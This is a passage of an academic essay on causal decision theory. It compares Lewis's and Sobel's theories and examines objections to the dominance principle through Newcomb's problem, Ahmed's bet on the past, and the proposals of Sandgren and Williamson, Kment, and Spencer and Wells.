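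Lewis's and Sobel's theories also differ in a way that does not depend on how certain the agent is. *The faulty signal problem* (Listwa 2018) explains that Wlodek Rabinowicz's "Two Causal Decision Theories: Lewis vs Sobel" (1982), which Sobel cited in his 1985 paper on dominance, used a counterexample to show that Lewis's theory applies to fewer decision problems than Sobel's. Lewis had thought the two theories equivalent. Listwa adds another counterexample, the Faulty Signal Problem, to prove that Lewis's theory fails to give a recommendation in a wider class of cases than Rabinowicz had recognised. He says these cases involve "counterfactual asymmetries".

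A coin bet shows how a theory like Lewis's can fail to give an answer. Suppose the bet gains $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, and nobody tosses the coin unless the agent bets. In the three possible worlds, the agent bets and wins, bets and loses, or declines. Suppose also that doing what one actually does always leads to what actually happens. Then "if I bet, I would win" is true in the winning world. In the declining world, we can say only that betting would have an even chance of winning.

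Each of the three worlds now has its own pattern of dependence, and no pattern is compatible with both acts. For example, the hypothesis that betting would have an even chance of winning is true only in a world where the agent declines. V(bet and K) is therefore undefined for that K. Assigning the combination a tiny probability would not help, because it is impossible, not just unlikely. Sobel's calculation still works. If the agent has probability 0.25 of betting and winning, 0.25 of betting and losing, and 0.5 of declining, the utility of betting is 0.25 × $6 + 0.25 × (−$4) + 0.5 × $1 = $1, which is the expected value of betting on a fair coin.

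Lewis can answer this case by denying that winning makes it true that the bet would have won, and saying that betting would have had an even chance of winning in all three worlds. A single hypothesis then covers all three, and betting is again worth $1. So the example counts against him only if the relevant conditionals depend on how the coin actually lands, as they do on the "centered" view of chance that Rabinowicz later defended in *Letters from Long Ago*.

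Listwa thinks the problem is more than technical. Lewis revises the agent's beliefs by conditioning on the act, which Listwa thinks reflects evidential decision theory's view of the agent as a producer of evidence. He thinks imaging better captures deliberation, in which agents suppose an act in a way that respects their views about causes. This seems a fair description of the two methods. But when Gallow's four conditions hold, the difference between the methods doesn't affect what either theory recommends, so the case for imaging rests on problems where those conditions fail.

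Lewis foresaw this possibility. He assumed, with misgivings, that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. He conceded that without this assumption his approach and Sobel's would differ, and that one might have to choose between them. His response was "let us cross that bridge if we come to it."

Joyce later argued that decision theorists do face cases where the facts fix no objective chance. In an example Gallow quotes, Joyce asks how likely it is, objectively, that if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would grow up to be a dentist. He answers that there is no such chance, because nothing in the actual facts makes any particular value reasonable. He favours Sobel's approach in such cases. But imaging still requires the agent to distribute probability over the worlds where the child exists, and if there are no facts about the chances, Joyce's constraints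 leave that distribution largely open. Sobel's formula then has a value where Lewis's has none, but only because the agent has supplied a number that the facts do not settle.

A participant in the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* goes further and calls the difference between the two kinds of theory cosmetic. On this view, the theorist uses information about what the act does and does not affect either to choose a partition or to set the probabilities used for supposing the act. The participant is right about where the causal information enters, but gives too little weight to the coin bet, where information that suffices for imaging does not yield a usable partition.

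### Does Sobel's conditional undermine the proof?

The causal requirement in Sobel's practical conditional creates a difficulty for his own theory. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, illustrates the appeal of this requirement with a case from Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and the theory is true. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank gave $1,000 to charity, contrary to what the laws determine, those laws would not hold, and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. That is plainly no reason to keep the money. Requiring results to be causal consequences can exclude this result, since giving money away does not cause a law of nature to be false.

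But Sobel's definition assigns weights to whole worlds, and a whole world includes everything that happened before the act. It is hard to see how that history could be a causal consequence of giving to charity. If no unactual world ever qualifies, an act's utility counts only the worlds in which the agent actually does it. For someone who has a free choice between $1 and $0.50 and is 90% sure of taking the $0.50, the smaller sum would then have a utility of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the larger only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Schwarz concludes that Sobel cannot have meant this.

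He then presents a dilemma that does not depend on the extreme reading. If every world that would result from an act also counts as its causal consequence, the requirement is redundant and (leaving chance aside) Sobel's theory reduces to that of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper. If some worlds that would result do not count, and the agent gives any probability to situations where this happens, the weights for the act add up to less than 1, which pulls its utility towards zero. For example, someone who cares only about doing A, and values every world with A in it at 1, would give A a utility below 1.

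The dominance proof still holds if the requirement is redundant. The proof assumes only that supposing an act distributes the full probability over worlds, and that a circumstance causally independent of the act stays fixed under that supposition. An ordinary conditional that holds fixed what the agent cannot influence satisfies both conditions. Sobel's restriction on dominance also remains, because it concerns whether the choice affects the circumstances in the table, not whether whole worlds are effects of the act.

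If the weights add up to less than 1, the proof fails at its third step, where the utility of an act given a circumstance is supposed to equal the entry in the table. Suppose act A is worth 10 in every circumstance and act B is worth 9, and the weights for A add up to 0.8 and those for B to 1. A dominates, but its utility is 8 and B's is 9. Subtracting 20 from every value should make no difference, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, but it gives A the higher utility, −8 against −11. Sobel cannot have intended a quantity whose ranking of acts depends on where zero is placed. Schwarz suspects that Sobel did not realise he was strengthening the ordinary conditional, and thought he was only picking out one of its readings. On that interpretation, the requirement is redundant and the proof works.

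## Objections to dominance over causally independent circumstances

Some critics describe cases where the choice has no effect on the circumstances, the decision table leaves out nothing that matters, and the dominant act still seems wrong. If they are right, Sobel's condition is not enough to make dominance reasoning valid.

### A bet on the past

*Causal Decision Theory is false* sets out Arif Ahmed's example, in which Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

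| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | gains $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | gains $1 | loses $10 |

P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She also thinks she is free, at least in the sense that a decision theory ought to apply to her choice.

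Nothing Suzie does now can change the laws or the state of the world in 10 million BC, so P is causally independent of her choice. Bet 1 is better by $9 whether or not P is true. If p is her probability for P, Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand to take Bet 1, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it to take Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is false.

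He criticizes a principle that causalists share. He uses Gibbard and Harper's formula and argues that any theory worth calling causal must prefer a dominant act when the agent knows that the columns are causally independent of the acts. He mentions Sobel only in notes.

Ahmed also divides the possibilities by whether the laws of nature hold up to and just after the choice. If they hold, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 gains $1. If they fail, Bet 1 gains $10 and Bet 2 loses $10. Since Suzie is certain that they hold, taking Bet 1 looks like betting against a certainty. A causalist can object to this division on the same grounds that Sobel's theory gives for objecting to "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" in Newcomb's problem. On the usual account of counterfactuals, if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and a small violation of the laws would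 have occurred just before her act. So whether the laws hold depends counterfactually on what she does. This reply is consistent, but it means that the causalist counts in favor of Bet 1 a $10 prize that Suzie could collect only if a law of nature failed.

The bet closely resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where Sobel's theory also counts a payoff that the agent is certain not to get. Ahmed sees two differences. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, and the causalists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Second, few people seriously believe in supernatural predictors, but many philosophers believe that we are both free and determined.

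A causalist could say that Suzie's choice does affect the past, perhaps by appealing to a theory on which causes are essentially means of control. P would then fail Sobel's test. Ahmed replies that, if determinism is true, every human action would then influence the distant past, a conclusion he rejects.

### Should impossible outcomes count?

Another reply is that Suzie has no decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, criticize a version of this reply that they find in Sobel's *Infallible predictors*. Sobel wrote that an agent facing a predictor who is incapable of error "cannot consistently so much as even think that both actions are open". Sandgren and Williamson apply the remark to determinism and object that, on Sobel's reasoning, someone convinced of determinism would never face a choice, because that person never thinks that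 more than one act is compatible with the past and the laws.

Joyce's version of the reply avoids this result by looking at how the agent frames the problem. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can list the circumstances as rain and no rain, neither of which settles what they will do. Suzie's payoffs depend on P itself, so her table has to include circumstances that settle her act. Joyce thinks that she is then only working out what she will do. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case where each circumstance rules out just one of three acts:

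| | P (rules out the first act) | Q (rules out the second) | R (rules out the third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third act | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the first act if P is probable enough, even though the agent could get the 100 only by doing what P rules out. That seems absurd. It does not help to say that the agent has no decision to make, because two acts remain possible whichever circumstance holds.

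Sandgren and Williamson propose "Selective Causal Decision Theory" instead. For each act, the agent sets aside the circumstances in which doing it would violate the laws of nature, scales up the probabilities of the remaining circumstances, and calculates expected utility as usual. In the three-act case, the first act then has an expected utility of 0 and the other two have 10 each. In Suzie's case, the only outcome left for Bet 1 is a loss of $1 and the only one left for Bet 2 is a gain of $1, so she should take Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

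They insist that this is still a causal theory. The agent ignores an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because the act is evidence against it. They leave open whether the agent must be certain that an outcome would violate the laws, or whether knowledge or high confidence is enough.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the selective theory can recommend two boxes in every Newcomb problem. A difficulty arises if the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then violate the laws, so the agent should set that outcome aside. As a result, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000.

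### Kment's restricted principle

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts a result of this kind and changes the dominance principle to fit it. He too aims at the principle and not at Sobel in particular. He thinks an agent should assess an act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. Write ◇A for the claim that A is compatible with all those facts taken together. Kment's principle applies to a countable partition whose circumstances are all possible as far as the agent knows, and each of which fixes one outcome for A and one for B. On his principle, A has higher utility than B if there is such a partition and:

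- The agent is certain that the truth of each circumstance is counterfactually independent of A and of B.
- For each circumstance S, P(S | ◇A) = P(S | ◇B) = P(S).
- In every circumstance, the outcome of A is at least as good as the outcome of B.
- In some circumstance with positive probability, the outcome of A is better.

Suppose Suzie's probability for P is one half. Because she is certain of determinism, she is certain that Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if she takes it. The probability of P is therefore 0 given ◇(Bet 1) and 1 given ◇(Bet 2). This violates the second condition, which is the new one, so she cannot use dominance to justify Bet 1.

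In Newcomb's problem, the principle supports taking both boxes if the agent is certain that the past and the laws do not settle the choice. The agent is then certain that both acts are possible, and the second condition holds trivially. But Kment disagrees with Sobel about the standard problem when the agent is certain of determinism, holding that such an agent should take one box even if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

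Kment considers the objection that this makes too much depend on a tiny change of belief. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws make one of the acts 99.99% probable without settling the choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Once the agent becomes certain of determinism, the values jump to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kment replies that the probabilities of a full box given ◇(one box) and given ◇(both boxes) jump as well. This explains the change to someone who already agrees that those probabilities matter, but it gives no separate reason to think they should matter.

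Kment's theory and the selective theory differ on some bets. Suppose that a coin with a 40% chance of heads was tossed yesterday. An agent who is certain of determinism must choose whether to raise an arm. Let P now be the proposition that the past and the laws rule out raising it. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising it is never worse and sometimes better, and by Kment's calculation the selective theory recommends it, because either act could win or lose without violating the laws. Kment objects that someone who raises an arm wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4, while someone who keeps it down wins if the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.6.

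Ahmed's challenge can also be posed without determinism. Let Q describe the distant past, and suppose that chancy laws make Q 20% probable given the first act and 80% probable given the second. The first act pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. The first is better by $2 whether or not Q is true, yet someone who takes it should expect to lose 20 cents, while someone who takes the second should expect to gain 20 cents. Both acts are compatible with the past and the laws, so Kment's restricted principle recommends the first. Sandgren and Williamson leave decisions under chancy laws for later work. Anyone persuaded by Ahmed's reasoning about Suzie has much the same reason to prefer the second act here, so the replies answer only part of the challenge.

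### Spencer and Wells on buttons and boxes

Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes, object to the principle of causal dominance itself, and their objection does not depend on determinism. *Why Take Both Boxes?* names Sobel as one of several causalists who rely on the principle. In their example, an agent must press a white or a black button, using either hand, and receives what is in the box of the same colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put $100 in the box whose button it expected the agent not to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5.

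| | $100 is in the white box | $100 is in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

The predictor is right about 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. For each button, using the right hand causally dominates using the left. But agents who use their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should press either button with the left hand, which is a dominated act.

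Two-boxers have to explain why the left-handers' greater wealth in the button case justifies their choice if one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't justify taking one box. They say that one-boxers get richer because their rooms contain more than a million dollars, while two-boxers' rooms contain $1,000. In the button case, every room contains $105, so two-boxers attribute the left-handers' greater wealth to better choices.

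A causalist can answer that the total reflects a difference in luck. The $100 is behind the chosen button for half the left-handers but only a tenth of the right-handers, and no agent can affect where it is. A left-hander still gives up $5, much as a one-boxer gives up $1,000.

Spencer and Wells's main explanation is that a quantity can guide a choice only if the agent has "stable access" to it. There must be some act that the agent can know to maximise the quantity, and the agent must still be able to know this on the assumption of choosing that act. Taking both boxes meets this condition, but no act in the button case does. If the agent settles on pressing the white button with the right hand, the money is probably in the black box, so that choice is worth $15 and pressing black with the right hand is worth $95. Settling on black with the right hand reverses these figures. If the agent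 settles on pressing either button with the left hand, the money is equally likely to be in either box, so using the right hand would be worth $55 instead of $50.

Spencer and Wells therefore replace the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Call the value of the outcome that an act would in fact produce its actual value. Their new argument has two premises:

1. If an agent can stably know that one act has the highest actual value, the agent is rationally required to choose it.
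2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can stably know this about taking both boxes.

The agent can know this without knowing what is in the opaque box. A one-boxer can reject the first premise by denying that an agent objectively ought to maximise actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the agent ought instead to maximise the value one would expect an act to have, given all the facts about which the acts provide no evidence. Spencer and Wells find the results implausible. In one case, an agent can take either a $40 envelope or one of two boxes. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or split the money equally between the boxes if it expected the agent to take the envelope. If box A holds the $100, it seems that the agent objectively ought to take box A, but Ahmed's suggestion implies that the agent objectively ought to take the envelope.

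Their theory preserves much of Sobel's principle. When one act causally dominates every other, an agent who knows their own mind and reasons perfectly must choose it, which covers any problem with just two acts, including Suzie's. Whichever bet she assumes she will take, she can know that Bet 1 has the higher actual value, because P would be the same either way. So the new argument also requires her to take Bet 1 and does not answer Ahmed.

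### Judging an act by the beliefs that follow it

Stable access involves asking what the agent would believe after choosing an act. But evaluating each act using the probabilities the agent would have after choosing it would turn causal decision theory into evidential decision theory.

As Fusco (2023) sets out the two formulas for expected utility, they differ only in how the agent supposes the act. The evidential weight is P(S | A), and Gibbard and Harper's causal weight is the probability of the conditional "if A, S". When the agent in fact does A, the nearest world where A is done is the actual world, as Ahmed notes in explaining that conditional. "If A, S" is then true exactly when S is true, so

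P(if A, S | A) = P(S | A)

Imaging gives the same result. Once the agent has learned A, all the probability is on worlds where A is done, and supposing A moves none of it. (This assumes, like the validity proof, that supposing the actual act changes nothing.)

In Newcomb's problem, the four relevant expected payoffs are:

| | Probabilities after choosing one box | Probabilities after choosing both |
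|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. Taking one box looks better only if the agent compares the acts' evidential values, $990,000 at the top left and $11,000 at the bottom right. If the agent uses different probabilities for each act, two acts can be ranked wrongly by causal standards. A causalist must therefore use the same probabilities for every act. The obvious ones to use are those the agent has before choosing, since later beliefs depend on which act the agent chooses.

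This also explains why Kment's theory tells a determinist to take one box. For someone certain of determinism, assuming that an act is compatible with the past and the laws amounts to assuming that the agent does it, so the causal weights become conditional probabilities. Ahmed's argument for Bet 2 likewise compares losing $1 given one choice with gaining $1 given the other. A causalist can reject that comparison for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, but must then accept that Suzie should make a bet she is certain to lose.

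### What two-boxing loses without dominance

Sobel remarked in 1986 that dominance is incidental to Newcomb's problem, which suggests that causal decision theory could do without it. In his Popcorn Problem, a man can go to the lobby for popcorn or stay in the cinema, and neither option dominates. Suppose that popcorn is worth 10 to him, the trip is worth −1, and he gives popcorn being available a probability of 0.05, which would rise to 0.9 if he learned that he was going. The causal value of going is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, and the evidential value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Staying is worth 0 on both theories. Sobel judges that the man should stay, which supports the causal calculation without appealing to dominance. The same kind of calculation favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

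But two-boxers cannot avoid counterexamples to dominance by appealing to the calculation. Spencer and Wells point out that a causally dominated act never has the highest causal expected utility. So if Suzie should take Bet 2, or the agent with the buttons should use the left hand, the rule of maximising causal expected utility is wrong too. Two-boxers could also no longer use the dominance argument, which matters because it does not rely on expected utility and one-boxers usually reject the causal formula from the start.

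It is doubtful that the dominance argument for taking both boxes would persuade a committed one-boxer. Kment shows that each theory can supply a condition on the circumstances that makes its own dominance principle valid. The condition is counterfactual independence for the causalist and probabilistic independence for the evidentialist. Each principle follows from its own theory, so the argument already relies on the kind of independence that a one-boxer rejects.
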